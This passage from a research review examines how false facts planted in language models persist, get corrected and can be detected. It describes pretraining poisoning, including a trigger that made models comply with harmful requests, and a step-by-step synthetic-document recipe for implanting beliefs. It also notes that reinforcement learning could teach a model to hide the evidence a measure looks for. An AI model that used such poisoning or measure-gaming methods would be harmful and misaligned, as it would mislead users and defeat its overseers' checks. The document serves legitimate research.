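| Later text | Web text, mathematics and code | 120 statements, repeated many times |
| Later tokens | 23 billion | about 2 million |
| Later training steps | about 5,750 | 2,048 |
| Competing answer | None stored | The true capital |

The training lengths differ by about 11,000 to 1 in tokens. But forgetting seems to depend more on the number of training steps, and the models with the leaked test items trained for only about three times as many steps. Length alone therefore probably doesn't explain the two results.

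The size of each step may matter too. Tian and Rizoiu used a learning rate of 0.000003, so each step changed the model very little. Bordt and colleagues found that models forget faster with stronger weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. With Tian and Rizoiu's settings, weight decay shrank the parameters by only about 0.006% over all 2,048 steps (2,048 × 0.000003 × 0.01). Repeating the later text may also have slowed forgetting, as it did for the test questions.

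A small amount of new text doesn't help much. Tian and Rizoiu ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it once each through a 128,000-token training stage, using background text the models had not seen before. Llama still gave the false capital in 11 of 12 sentences, and Gemma did so in all 12.

The larger the dose of false text, the more the model has to forget before the true answer becomes the likelier one again. Suppose the true answer starts with a log-likelihood margin of 6 over the false one. A light dose lowers the margin by 7, to −1, and the true answer becomes likelier again once the model loses about 14% of that change. A heavy dose lowers the margin by 16, to −10, and the model would have to lose 62.5% of the change. If the false text also damaged the stored true answer, even complete forgetting of the falsehood might not restore it.

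Memorised test items also differ from false facts. A model that forgets the answer to a mathematics problem can still try to work it out, so its score returns to that of the clean copy. But a model that has learned a false capital for France can't work out the true one, and text about other countries contains nothing that favours Paris. The model therefore keeps preferring the false capital unless it forgets it faster than it forgets Paris.

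The rise from 121 to 146 may have occurred because training on short geography statements made the models more likely to begin an answer with a city, rather than because they came to favour the false capitals more strongly. In direct comparisons of the two answers, models of this size and dose had preferred the false capital every time before the extra training. Afterwards, they preferred the true one in 14 of 165 comparisons.

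A model can also stop giving an answer without losing what it learned. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one after another. The finished model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first 19 facts when they taught each fact by repeating a single statement, and 46% when they used varied examples.

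When O'Neill and colleagues taught the later facts through varied examples instead of repeated statements, accuracy on an earlier fact rose by 38 percentage points. Changing how they taught the earlier fact made no clear difference. In 54 cases where a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact, it typically still had 69% of the original gain in the fact's log probability. About two-thirds of its wrong answers contained material from a fact it had learned later. The newer facts seem to have interfered with the older ones without erasing them. O'Neill and colleagues caution that they measured the probability of only one sentence per fact and did not show that the model could recover the answer. Repeated statements also changed the model's parameters more, which could explain part of the difference in accuracy.

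A falsehood that no longer appears in a model's answers may thus still be stored in its parameters.

### True statements of the same fact

Tian and Rizoiu also tested direct correction. In one study with Qwen2.5-1.5B, they replaced all the true statements about 11 capitals with false ones, giving each country the capital of another on the list. They then trained the model on the true statements for 2,048 steps, or about 2.1 million tokens. They gave the same correction to a clean copy, which had seen only true statements.

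The corrected models preferred the true capital in 96.4% to 100% of direct comparisons. Tian and Rizoiu then had them play a game in which a fixed rule picks one of eight cities based on the model's yes-or-no answers. Answers from the models that had once learned false capitals led to the right city on 10.8% of boards, slightly below the 12.5% expected from random choice. Models that had never learned the false capitals but received the same correction scored 88.4%.

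A lingering belief in the false capitals can't explain this. Before the correction, the same models scored between 81% and 94% in the game, so their performance collapsed during the correction. Afterwards, the rule picked the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards. The models' yes-or-no answers had become almost useless, favouring "true" for 50.1% of the questions where that was correct and 49.0% of the others.

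One possible explanation is that the correction changed these models much more than the clean ones. A clean model already gives the true capital a high probability, so training on it again changes the model only slightly. A model that has learned a false capital needs larger changes, which may damage other abilities that depend on the same parameters. A useful control would be a clean model trained on equally surprising new facts, with no earlier falsehood to correct.

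This result comes from a single model and three runs, each with a different set of 11 countries. Tian and Rizoiu considered nine combinations of model and type of fact, including atomic numbers and postal abbreviations. In six, the models played the game too poorly even before any training on falsehoods. In two more, at least one clean copy fell below the required score after the correction, so the losses can't be attributed to the falsehoods.

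Correction did less harm when the false statements had appeared beside the true ones. In the models trained on 1,000 false and 465 true statements per capital, correction restored the preference for the true capital in all 165 comparisons after 512 steps and in 163 after 2,048. Game accuracy fell only from 88.8% to 82.7%. The effect of correction was sometimes better and sometimes worse than in the clean models. This study's training data is closer to ordinary web text, where false claims seldom replace every true statement. The study also used the same model family and only three runs. Because it differed from the replacement study in other ways, the surviving true statements may not be the only reason for the better outcome.

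Even here, the corrected models still differed from models that had never seen the falsehoods. Their median margin in favour of the true capital was 4.5 to 5.1, depending on the run, compared with 12.9 to 16.8 for clean models that were also given the corrections. Assuming for simplicity that the margin falls at a steady rate, the previously misled models would need about a third as much false text as the clean ones to flip to the false capital. When Tian and Rizoiu told the models to use the false capital, the previously misled ones chose it on 125 of 165 boards and the clean ones on 72.

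Restoring the correct answer to a direct question may take relatively little text. In another single run, a Gemma model answered all 48 factual questions correctly after 32 presentations of each true capital. In related tests with Llama and Gemma, the correct answers also persisted through another 512,000 tokens that didn't mention the target countries. The models had known these capitals before the false training, so relearning them may have been easier. An obscure fact that a model never learned properly might need more correction.

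### Post-training

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, ran the main early test of whether planted beliefs survive post-training. They pretrained models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were planted. The planted text covered 50 false factual comparisons, such as Mont Blanc being taller than Mount Everest, and 50 product comparisons with an arbitrary favourite, such as HP printers being better than Epson's.

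For each pair, the researchers wrote 50 questions, used 40 in training and kept 10 for testing. They then trained the models on example answers and on pairs of better and worse responses, two standard steps of post-training. After both steps, the models still preferred the planted answer more often than clean models did. One 7-billion-parameter model wrote that Texas is slightly smaller than California and gave false areas for both states.

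This dose was larger than its 0.1% share of tokens suggests. It amounts to 100 million tokens, or about 1 million per comparison if the researchers divided them evenly. The planted conversations were short, and at 50 tokens each, there would have been around 20,000 per comparison. They were also formatted as chats between a user and an assistant, which probably helped the effect carry over into post-training. Ordinary false web pages might have a weaker effect.

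The same paper reports an effect at a token share of only 0.001%, which was also the lowest share in the vaccine experiment. But that effect came from a different attack, in which a trigger phrase made the model produce nonsense. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether so small a share could change a model's beliefs.

The post-training data probably contained little or nothing about the planted comparisons. For a false belief about Mont Blanc, it was therefore more like unrelated text than a correction, and there was far less of it than pretraining data. Another result from the paper fits this explanation. Zhang and colleagues planted conversations in which a trigger phrase made the assistant comply with harmful requests. Post-training included many examples of safe answers, and afterwards the models were not measurably less safe than clean ones. The comparison is imperfect, because the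 trigger often made the models write incoherently, and they may never have learned the harmful behaviour well.

Later work suggests that post-training can bring back what a model seemed to have forgotten. After the effect of the leaked test items had faded, Kocyigit and Yildirim trained their models on other questions from the same benchmarks, using either worked solutions or reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. The models that had seen the test items then scored more than 2 percentage points higher than the clean ones in all but one case, and about 4 points higher in one case.

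These gaps are small given the size of the tests. At an accuracy of 60%, the margin of error for the difference between two models is about 3.7 points on GSM8K, which has 1,319 test questions, and about 6 points on the 500 tasks in MBPP. These margins don't include chance differences between training runs. The main evidence is that nearly all the gaps are in the same direction.

After training on worked solutions, the lead appeared only on the leaked tests, as it would if the models had recovered memorised answers. After reinforcement learning, a smaller lead also appeared on similar tests that had not leaked, so part of that gain probably came from general improvement. The post-training closely resembled the leaked material, so general assistant training might not bring back a forgotten claim about vaccines.

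Tian and Rizoiu trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on text that gave Beijing as the capital of Spain, alternated with ordinary instruction examples. In the one completed pair of runs, the model still preferred Beijing in all five direct comparisons, though it led to Madrid on all 150 game boards. The experiment doesn't show what effect the instruction examples would have if they came after the false text.

### Does the latest statement win?

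If a model is trained on all the false statements before the true ones, the true ones have a clear advantage because they come later. Order matters much less when the two are mixed throughout training.

Chen (2026), in *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on problems written under two incompatible conventions. Both conventions were correct, so neither had the advantage of being true. When one set came entirely after the other, the finished model used one convention, apparently the later one, in 87% of cases. When the sets alternated or came in random order, the share was between 41% and 49%.

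The result also depended on the learning rate, which developers usually lower toward the end of a run. In Chen's experiments with a falling rate, short and long alternating blocks gave similar results. With a constant rate, the shares for the same arrangements differed by up to 22 percentage points. A constant rate gives the last few blocks more weight, while a falling rate averages over a longer period. Pretraining data is usually shuffled, so true and false statements would mostly be mixed. A correction added after pretraining is more like a separate block at the end.

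A falling learning rate also means that the final steps of a run may have less influence than slightly earlier ones. In AdamW, the most common training algorithm for language models, the direct contribution of a step to the finished model is proportional to

learning rate at that step × fraction of the update left after later weight decay

Early updates shrink the most, while very late ones are small to begin with. If the learning rate falls in a straight line to zero, the contribution peaks when a fraction √τ of the run remains, where

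τ = 1 / (peak learning rate × weight decay × number of steps)

If we ignore the short warm-up at the start, the peak comes with about 32% of the run left when τ = 0.1 and 10% left when τ = 0.01. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (Bergsma, Dey and Hestness, 2025) adds a correction that moves the peak later, because early updates become less useful as the rest of the model changes.

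They tested this by placing 5 billion tokens of code-rich text at ten different points in a 50-billion-token run. The text helped most when placed at the point in training from which the finished model retained text best. In a run where the learning rate dropped sharply after 70% of the steps, that point came before the drop. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) similarly reports that, with a gradually falling learning rate, saving the target data for the end worked worse than spreading it evenly. These experiments measured general performance, but they suggest that false claims may have less effect in the last few steps than somewhat earlier.

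Spacing may matter as well as recency. In Bordt and colleagues' smaller models, test questions left the strongest trace when they were spread evenly over training, a weaker one when seen mostly late, and the weakest when seen mostly early. In Wei and colleagues' model, however, late insertions left the strongest trace. The results may differ because Wei and colleagues confined all the insertions to one part of the run, while Bordt and colleagues compared questions that fell earlier or later by chance.

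Falsehoods that appear only at the start of a long pretraining run are the least likely to survive. Bordt and colleagues estimate from published training settings that the direct contribution of the first 40% of OLMo-7B's training had decayed to almost nothing by the end. For the much larger Llama 3 405B, they estimate the same for the first 10%. Early text can still affect the model indirectly by influencing what it learns next, and a common falsehood would normally keep appearing throughout the run.

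Models also retain some information about when they learned something. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, trained Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of facts about randomly named people, one set after another. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal values, to distinguish people in the first set from people in the last. The probe was right about 90% of the time, even for people it had not been trained on. After the model had trained for another 30 passes through all six sets mixed together, probe accuracy was still about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

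When the researchers trained the model on an earlier set again, its internal values for that set moved to the "most recent" end of the scale. Training longer on a set also moved its values in that direction, so they partly reflect how much the model trained on the set. After extra training, the model could itself name, with about 80% accuracy, the stage at which it had learned about a person.

A model could in principle use this information to favour a correction over an older falsehood. But the six sets never contradicted one another, so the experiment doesn't show that models do this. A preference for recent information would also help a new falsehood displace an older truth.

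## Telling recited falsehoods from beliefs the model reasons with

A model that names the wrong city as a country's capital may have learned only one false sentence, or it may use the false capital whenever it reasons about that country. Asking for the capital can't distinguish these cases, because training on the sentence alone is enough to produce the wrong answer.

Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen model to give Beijing as the capital of Spain, but the model clearly recited this claim without reasoning with it. It preferred Beijing in every direct comparison, yet its answers in their game always led to Madrid.

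A model can also reason from a claim it rejects. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) trained Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. The model then applied the inverse-cube law to a physics problem. But when the researchers showed it descriptions of both laws and asked which was more likely to be true, it picked the inverse-square law.

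Measuring belief depth therefore takes several tests. To check whether the tests work, researchers need models that have learned a known falsehood. They usually make these models with synthetic document finetuning.

### Planting a claim with synthetic documents

Wang and colleagues describe the method in these steps:

1. The researchers start with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the false claim is true. It includes background, supporting evidence and consequences. A matching description of the true version serves for the tests.
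2. A language model condenses the false description into a list of key facts.
3. For each key fact, it lists types of document that might mention the fact, such as news articles or textbooks, and then specific ideas for each type.
4. It writes several documents for each idea, with the full description in view.
5. It criticises and rewrites each document to remove contradictions, stray statements of the true fact and placeholders such as "[Name here]".
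6. The researchers train the target model on the documents, usually 40,000 of them, by ordinary next-token prediction.

Consistent support for the claim across documents seems to matter most. The rewriting step at first appeared to make a large difference, but the researchers later found that a bug had kept the full description out of step 4, so many first drafts contradicted the claim. Once they fixed the bug, rewriting helped only modestly. Slocum and colleagues likewise found that clear, consistent support for the claim mattered much more than how realistic the documents were. It made no difference whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none. Other evidence shows that models favour reliable-looking sources, but here every document agreed, so there was no conflict between sources to resolve.

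Slocum and colleagues refined the method by mixing in one ordinary web document for every synthetic one and starting each synthetic document with a fixed tag that the model did not have to predict. Without these changes, the trained models tended to bring up the planted claim in unrelated answers.

At about 500 tokens each, 40,000 documents contain 20 million tokens on a single claim, which is 20 times as much false text as the lowest dose in the vaccine experiment.

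### Three tests of belief depth

Slocum and colleagues planted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and tested each in three ways.

The first test is whether the model uses the false claim in tasks that don't mention it. One such claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write smart-oven software, write safety rules for a commercial bakery, and make a Fermi estimate (a rough calculation from a chain of assumptions) of a bakery's maintenance budget. Hotter ovens wear out sooner, so believing the claim should affect the budget estimate.

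Another planted claim was that financial traders unconsciously favour prices linked to the Fibonacci sequence. The researchers asked for the yearly tuition revenue of graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance. The document-trained model used the invented research behind the claim to explain demand for them, while a model with directly edited weights estimated the revenue without mentioning the claim.

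A second language model judged whether each answer matched the false version or the true one. The researchers excluded unclear answers, and doing so can make a belief look more common than it is. If a model gives 10 false answers, 5 true ones and 35 unclear ones, the rate of false answers is 67% without the unclear answers and 20% with them.

The second test is whether the claim survives a challenge. The researchers told the model that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that supported the claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns.

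Researchers planted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that can reason at length before it answers, to see whether longer reasoning would expose the falsehoods. Up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning made almost no difference. The model started with one version of a claim and ended with the other in at most 10% of cases. This may be because current models get little practice in questioning what they take to be facts when they are trained to reason.

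The third test looks inside the model with a truth probe, a linear probe that separates true statements from false ones. In the version that Wang and colleagues used for Haiku, the researcher records the model's internal values for many true and many false statements and averages each group. The difference between the averages gives a direction:

truth direction = average(true statements) − average(false statements)

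The further a new statement's internal values lie along this direction, the more the model represents it like a true statement. Wang and colleagues built their probe from 200 pairs of correct and incorrect translations between Spanish and English. The probe then sorted simple statements about cities and number sizes into true and false with about 95% accuracy, so it had picked up something more general than translation.

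### Prompts, weight edits and documents

Slocum and colleagues compared document training with prompting and direct editing, which take less compute. They had a language model write 20 persuasive sets of instructions for each claim and used the most effective as the prompt. For editing, they used AlphaEdit, which alters the weights that link a subject to an object, for example to replace 350°F with 450°F as the baking temperature for cakes.

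Only document training produced false claims that models both reasoned with and defended. Prompted models used the claims in related reasoning about as readily, but they often abandoned them when the researchers argued with the models or told them to examine their beliefs. Edited models did poorly throughout, and more edits per claim didn't reliably help. The editing method, AlphaEdit, was at a disadvantage because it handles short associations, such as the one between France and Paris, and the researchers had to break their detailed stories into single sentences to use it.

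How well it worked depended on how plausible the claim was. The researchers sorted the claims into four categories:

| Category | Example | Result of document training |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Deep by every test, but often plausible to the model beforehand |
| Event before that date | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022 | Withstands challenge; some claims pass the strictest probe |
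| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Withstands challenge; the strictest probe detects it |
| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Affects some answers, but often fails under scrutiny |

The original model's probabilities predicted much of this variation. When the researchers gave it questions with a true and a false option before any training, the log probability of the false option explained about 60% of the differences between claims on most tests. The model's explicit ratings of each claim's plausibility predicted success less well. These results support the calculation in which a falsehood has to overcome the log-likelihood margin the model starts with, though that calculation covers only direct answers.

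Slocum and colleagues also varied the number of documents from 500 to 40,000. With 10,000, models gave the false answer to most direct questions about plausible claims. Adding more documents still made models more likely to accept egregious claims, and more likely to choose the false version in a harder test that showed them full descriptions of both the true and false versions.

Variety had a different effect from quantity. With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, using many different writing prompts instead of paraphrasing one description made little difference on direct questions but a large difference on related reasoning. Researchers who tested only direct questions would therefore miss that varied documents produce a much deeper belief than the same number of paraphrases.

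The ordinary web text, which made up half of the documents, did not greatly weaken belief in the planted claim. It rarely concerned that claim, so nearly all the text on the topic was still false. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, tested a much smaller share of planted documents. They trained Qwen3-32B on documents that describe the users of AI chatbots as mostly out to exploit others. The model's stated beliefs about users shifted even when these documents made up 1% of the tokens in a short training run after pretraining. A broad claim about people's motives may, however, be easier to instill than a false capital or a false law of physics.

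### False facts supplied in a prompt

Document training needs a new run for every claim. Sutradhar and Roger tried to avoid this by training a model on tagged facts. They counted an answer as belief only if the model acted on the fact and never mentioned the tag or the prompt as its source, even in its reasoning.

On simple questions about false facts absent from training, Qwen3-8B met this standard in 9% of cases before training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. Beyond 100 facts, each tenfold increase added about 10 percentage points. Longer training probably doesn't explain the gain by itself. Runs with more facts were longer because each fact came with 100 documents, but in a separate experiment with 40 facts, five times as many documents per fact raised the rate only from 28% to 32%.

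The rule about mentioning the source greatly changes the result. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model acted on the tagged fact about 90% of the time, but it did so without citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases, so it was mostly following an instruction.

Even in the smaller model, these beliefs were less robust than document-trained ones. When a question assumed the true fact, models trained on documents about that one fact kept to the false version more often in every category. They also kept to it more often after a user objected twice. In a test with 80 facts, the model trained on tagged facts still asserted the false version after two objections in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model.

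Sutradhar and Roger then looked for signs of disbelief inside the model. They used a Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens that Churina and colleagues used. It translates the internal values at a middle layer into words by estimating how those values would affect the final output. At each position, the researchers counted how many of the ten top-ranked tokens were words for falsity, such as "wrong", "untrue" and "mistaken". Their list of such words includes Chinese ones because the lens returns both English and Chinese for Qwen. The table shows the average count over the middle layers, just after the model has read the fact.

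| Model | Fact in the prompt | Falsity words among the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Trained on documents about one false fact | That fact | 0.006 |
| Trained on documents about one false fact | A different false fact | 0.324 |
| Trained on many tagged facts | New, true | 0.010 |
| Trained on many tagged facts | New, false | 0.013 |

By this measure, the model trained on tagged facts treated new falsehoods as it did truths. However, the count had almost no correlation (0.03) with whether this model defended a fact against objections. The training also made the models less sensitive to falsehoods in general. False statements in the prompt but outside the tag produced a count of 1.74 in the original model and only 0.31 to 0.34 in the trained ones. A low count may therefore partly reflect this general loss of sensitivity rather than belief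 in the particular statement.

### Training against the measure

Sutradhar and Roger added a stage of reinforcement learning to stop the model from citing the tag. It rewarded the model for acting on the false fact without ever naming the prompt as its source. This raised the measured belief further, and on some tests it matched the level reached with document training.

But the reward was almost the same as the tests' definition of belief. As Sutradhar and Roger warn, the model could have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the fact any more than before. In one failed run with a higher learning rate, the belief rate reached 100%, but this score was misleading. The model's written reasoning had shrunk to almost nothing, leaving little text that could reveal whether it was following instructions.

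The reinforcement learning never rewarded a low count of falsity words, so the lens gives partly independent evidence. After that training, the count predicted which facts the model abandoned, with a correlation of −0.37. If anyone trained a model to lower the count, the count would lose its value as evidence in the same way.

The same problem can arise without reinforcement learning. If a developer repairs a model by training it on the questions that exposed a falsehood, correct answers to those questions no longer show that the falsehood is gone. The developer would need new questions, preferably ones that require related reasoning.

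### Do truth probes detect truth?

A probe finds whatever separates the true statements from the false ones in its training examples. That could be truth, but it could also be how familiar a statement is or how often people assert it.

Slocum and colleagues tested this with a stricter probe. They planted 20 false and 20 true claims in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The test also included 20 facts they had not planted. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 topics and applied it to the remaining one, repeating this for every topic. The probe identified most of the planted falsehoods, but it missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

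Without the planted true claims, a probe could succeed by detecting that a claim came from synthetic documents. When the researchers removed them, the probe did catch more of the falsehoods about past events. Even with the true claims included, the probe partly relied on features that respond to hypothetical situations and to how normal a text seems, possibly because the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise. So a probe may distinguish a planted falsehood from a true claim even if the model believes the falsehood.

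A positive result from a standard probe isn't conclusive evidence of belief either. In the same study, the standard probe also classified claims supplied only by a prompt as true, although the models often abandoned those claims when challenged. The probe may therefore detect claims that a model accepts only temporarily.

The simplest versions of the objection have good replies. Kumar and colleagues took their truth direction from the original model, using statements about cities and translations, and applied it unchanged to the trained models. Each model represented its own training claims as truer than the competing ones. The result held when the researchers negated the claims. If the direction had measured only familiarity with the subject, a claim and its negation should have scored about the same. *What happens when you train models on false facts* also describes earlier evidence that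 such directions affect what a model does. In those experiments, shifting a model's internal values along the truth direction changed its judgments of what is true.

### Is the model playing a part?

The other main objection is that a model may act as if it believes a claim without actually believing it. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* supports this objection with a control in which Llama 3.3 70B was told to pretend that a false claim about honey going bad was true. The model scored 100% on all four of Wang and colleagues' question-based tests, higher than a copy trained on 10,000 documents. It still scored close to 100% when further instructions told it that it had learned something false, or supplied the true version.

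Slocum and colleagues ran a similar control on the same type of model and got a different result. Their pretending model also did well on direct questions, but it often dropped the claim when told to scrutinise its reasoning, while the document-trained models mostly kept it. The wording of the instructions probably explains the disagreement, so surviving scrutiny can't rule out role-play on its own.

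A better test gives the model a reason to stop pretending. Developers train assistants to avoid harm, so a model that is only pretending to believe a false claim should drop it when someone could get hurt. When Slocum and colleagues ran this test, the pretending model used the false claims much less often than the document-trained one. This held for subtle errors and for claims about events before the end of the model's training data.

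This test can also fail. The honey experiment's author repeated it with the claim that bleach is a good sports drink and didn't get the clear separation they had expected. A commenter on the post pointed out that the document-trained model had barely learned the claim, and suggested using claims that are harmless alone and dangerous only in combination with something else. The author also found that DeepSeek's R1 gave harmful answers inside a scenario it described as fictional in its reasoning, so a model's tendency to avoid harm doesn't always make it drop a role.

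Role-play matters most in experiments where a prompt supplies the false claim. It is a smaller worry when the model learned the claim from its training data, because nobody has told it to pretend. The model can still imitate a kind of speaker, such as a forum user who holds the false view, so researchers should ask about the claim in several settings.

### A test battery for one suspected falsehood

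Suppose a model may have learned that water boils at a *higher* temperature on mountains. In fact, the boiling point falls with altitude, to about 88°C in La Paz. These five tests would show how deep the error goes:

| Test | Example | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Direct probe | Log-likelihood margin between "lower" and "higher" in ten wordings, plus written answers | Matched control |
| Related reasoning | Does pasta take longer to cook in La Paz? How much gas does a canteen there use? | Matched control |
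| Challenge | Two objections without evidence, then descriptions of both versions | The same objections to a true fact |
| Stakes | Can I boil my jars of fruit for less time at 3,000 metres? | The control model, told to pretend |
| Internal readout | Truth probe built from unrelated statements, applied to the claim and its negation | Matched control |

The challenge test includes a true fact to check whether the model gives in to anyone who objects. Slocum and colleagues found that a simulated web search describing the true version made document-trained models drop many planted claims, but a search describing the false version swayed the original model about as strongly. Giving way to such evidence is therefore a weak sign of how firmly a model held the claim.

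If no matched control exists, an earlier version of the model or a similar model from another developer can serve as a rough one. With 50 questions per test, two models have to differ by about 20 percentage points for the difference to be unlikely to be chance. The questions should also have clearly different answers depending on whether the model reasons from the true claim or the false one. Asking whether something is longer or shorter works better than asking for a Fermi estimate alone, since rough estimates vary widely even when the model has the fact right.

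| Direct answer | Related reasoning | Challenge and stakes | Truth probe | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | True | Gives way | Claim looks false | The model recites the claim |
| False | False | Gives way, but defends true facts | Mixed | It uses the claim without holding it firmly |
| False | False | Gives way, also on true facts | Mixed | It yields to pressure, so the depth is unclear |
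| False | False | Holds, except when someone could get hurt | Either | Role-play, or caution from safety training |
| False | False | Holds throughout | Claim looks true | A deep belief |
| False | False | Holds throughout | Claim looks false | Probably a belief, with a probe that tracks something else |
| True | False | Varies | Mixed | A correction changed the direct answer but not the reasoning |
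| Erratic, also on unrelated facts | Erratic | Erratic | Unreliable | General damage, which reveals nothing about this claim |

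## From a false answer to false summaries and decisions

People usually ask a model for summaries, plans and recommendations that depend on facts, rather than just the facts themselves. The harm from a false claim the model has adopted therefore depends on how far it spreads beyond direct answers. Tian and Rizoiu measured this spread in two experiments, one using a guessing game about capitals and the other using written accounts of the 2019–20 Australian bushfires.

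### Guess the Capital

The game has a board of eight cards, each naming a capital city. One card shows the true capital of a country, one shows the false capital from the training text, and the other six are distractors. The model never sees the whole board. It answers seven questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?", and a program uses a fixed rule to pick a card based on the answers, so the pick can change only if the answers change. The training text contains nothing about the game.

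Here is an invented board for France, with Berlin as the false capital. A 1 means that the question names that city.

| Card | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris (true) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Berlin (false) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rome | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Madrid | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vienna | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
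| Lisbon | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Oslo | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cairo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The program writes each yes as 1 and each no as 0, then picks the card whose row has the fewest mismatches with the answers. Any two rows differ in exactly four places. For example, Paris and Berlin differ on questions 1, 2, 5 and 6 and match on the other three.

If the model answers everything truthfully except question 1, its answers have one mismatch with Paris and three with Berlin, so the program still picks Paris. If it gives the Berlin answer to three of the four separating questions, the program picks Berlin. If it gives the Berlin answer to questions 1 and 2 only, Paris, Berlin and Lisbon tie with two mismatches each. The program then breaks the tie by how strongly the model favoured each answer, so it can pick Lisbon even when the model's answers are split between Paris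 and Berlin.

For each answer, the researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to "true" and "false". They also ask about the four cities that the question leaves out and combine the two results, which cancels any general tendency to answer "true".

### High recall, few false picks

For the two smallest models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, 1,000 false statements per country gave the 68% topic share and 35% token share calculated earlier. With 500 false statements and the same 465 true ones, the topic share was about 52% and the token share about 21%.

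At a topic share of 52%, frequency matching predicts a near tie, and in the direct probes both models preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. At 68%, they never preferred it. The table compares game results with those of matched controls at 1,000 false statements per country, averaged over five training runs for each model.

| Model | False capital preferred in direct probes | False card picked, control | False card picked, false training | True card picked, control | True card picked, false training |
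|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 1.6% | 5.6% | 88.7% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% | 4.9% | 91.4% | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4% | 6.8% | 84.7% | 79.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% |
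| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 84.2% | 78.9% |

Nearly every direct probe favoured the false capital, but false training made models pick the false card only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often. If the models had used the false capital as competently as the controls used the true one, they would have picked the false card on 56% to 99% of boards.

All eight models moved in the same direction, which makes a general effect likely, but some of the individual increases are weak evidence. Llama-3.1-8B made more mistakes of every kind after false training, and the false card accounted for about a quarter of its wrong picks both before and after. Its 1.7-point increase may therefore reflect worse play in general. Qwen3.5-9B's results varied greatly between runs. At 4,000 false statements per country, it picked the false card 5.3% of the time on average, with a standard deviation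 of 9.2 points. Three runs with rates of 16%, 0% and 0% would give those figures.

Part of the gap comes from the program, which corrects isolated errors, but most of it was already in the model's answers. The false capital lost most of its influence when the model had to check it against a list and answer true or false. When Tian and Rizoiu had the 0.5-billion-parameter model choose directly among the eight cities, it chose the false capital 94.5% of the time. On a single true-or-false question that separated the two capitals, it favoured the false side on 42.4% of boards, compared with 27% to 29% for the controls.

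A rough calculation shows how the program reduces this further. If a model gives each of the four separating answers independently and favours the false side 42.4% of the time, the false card should get at least three of them on 21% of boards. If the model favours the false side 28% of the time, that falls to 7%. The observed rates were close, at 21.3% and 6.9%, although the calculation ignores ties and the other three questions. The model therefore seems to have favoured the false capital independently in each answer, rather than consistently on some boards and not on others. The calculation fits the 1.5-billion-parameter model less well, predicting 3% where the observed rate was 5.6%.

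The true statements in the training text don't explain why the models acted on the false capital so rarely. The researchers removed all of those statements in a single run for each of the two small models. Even then, the share of boards that moved from the true card to the false one exceeded the normal disagreement between truthful models by only 4.2 and 1.5 percentage points.

The control copy of Qwen3.5-9B could use a capital in the game almost perfectly, picking the right card on 99.4% of boards, so poor play does not explain the gap either. After training on false claims, the model named the false capital in nearly every direct probe but still picked the true card 96.1% of the time.

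### False picks from facts that pass the probe

Even when a model answered the direct question correctly, its decisions could still be affected. In the 0.5-billion-parameter model, the 15 cases that passed the direct probe at the lower dose accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the model switched from the true card to the false one. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, they accounted for 12 of 18. Between two truthfully trained copies, the comparable numbers were 3 boards and 1.5 boards on average.

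With this normal disagreement subtracted, the smaller model's picks shifted on 6.1% of boards for facts that passed the probe and 6.6% for facts that failed. The true difference could be anywhere from 6.5 points in one direction to 5 in the other. Neither the log-likelihood margin nor its drop relative to the control reliably predicted which countries' boards would change, but with only 11 countries in each run, a moderate relationship could easily have gone unnoticed.

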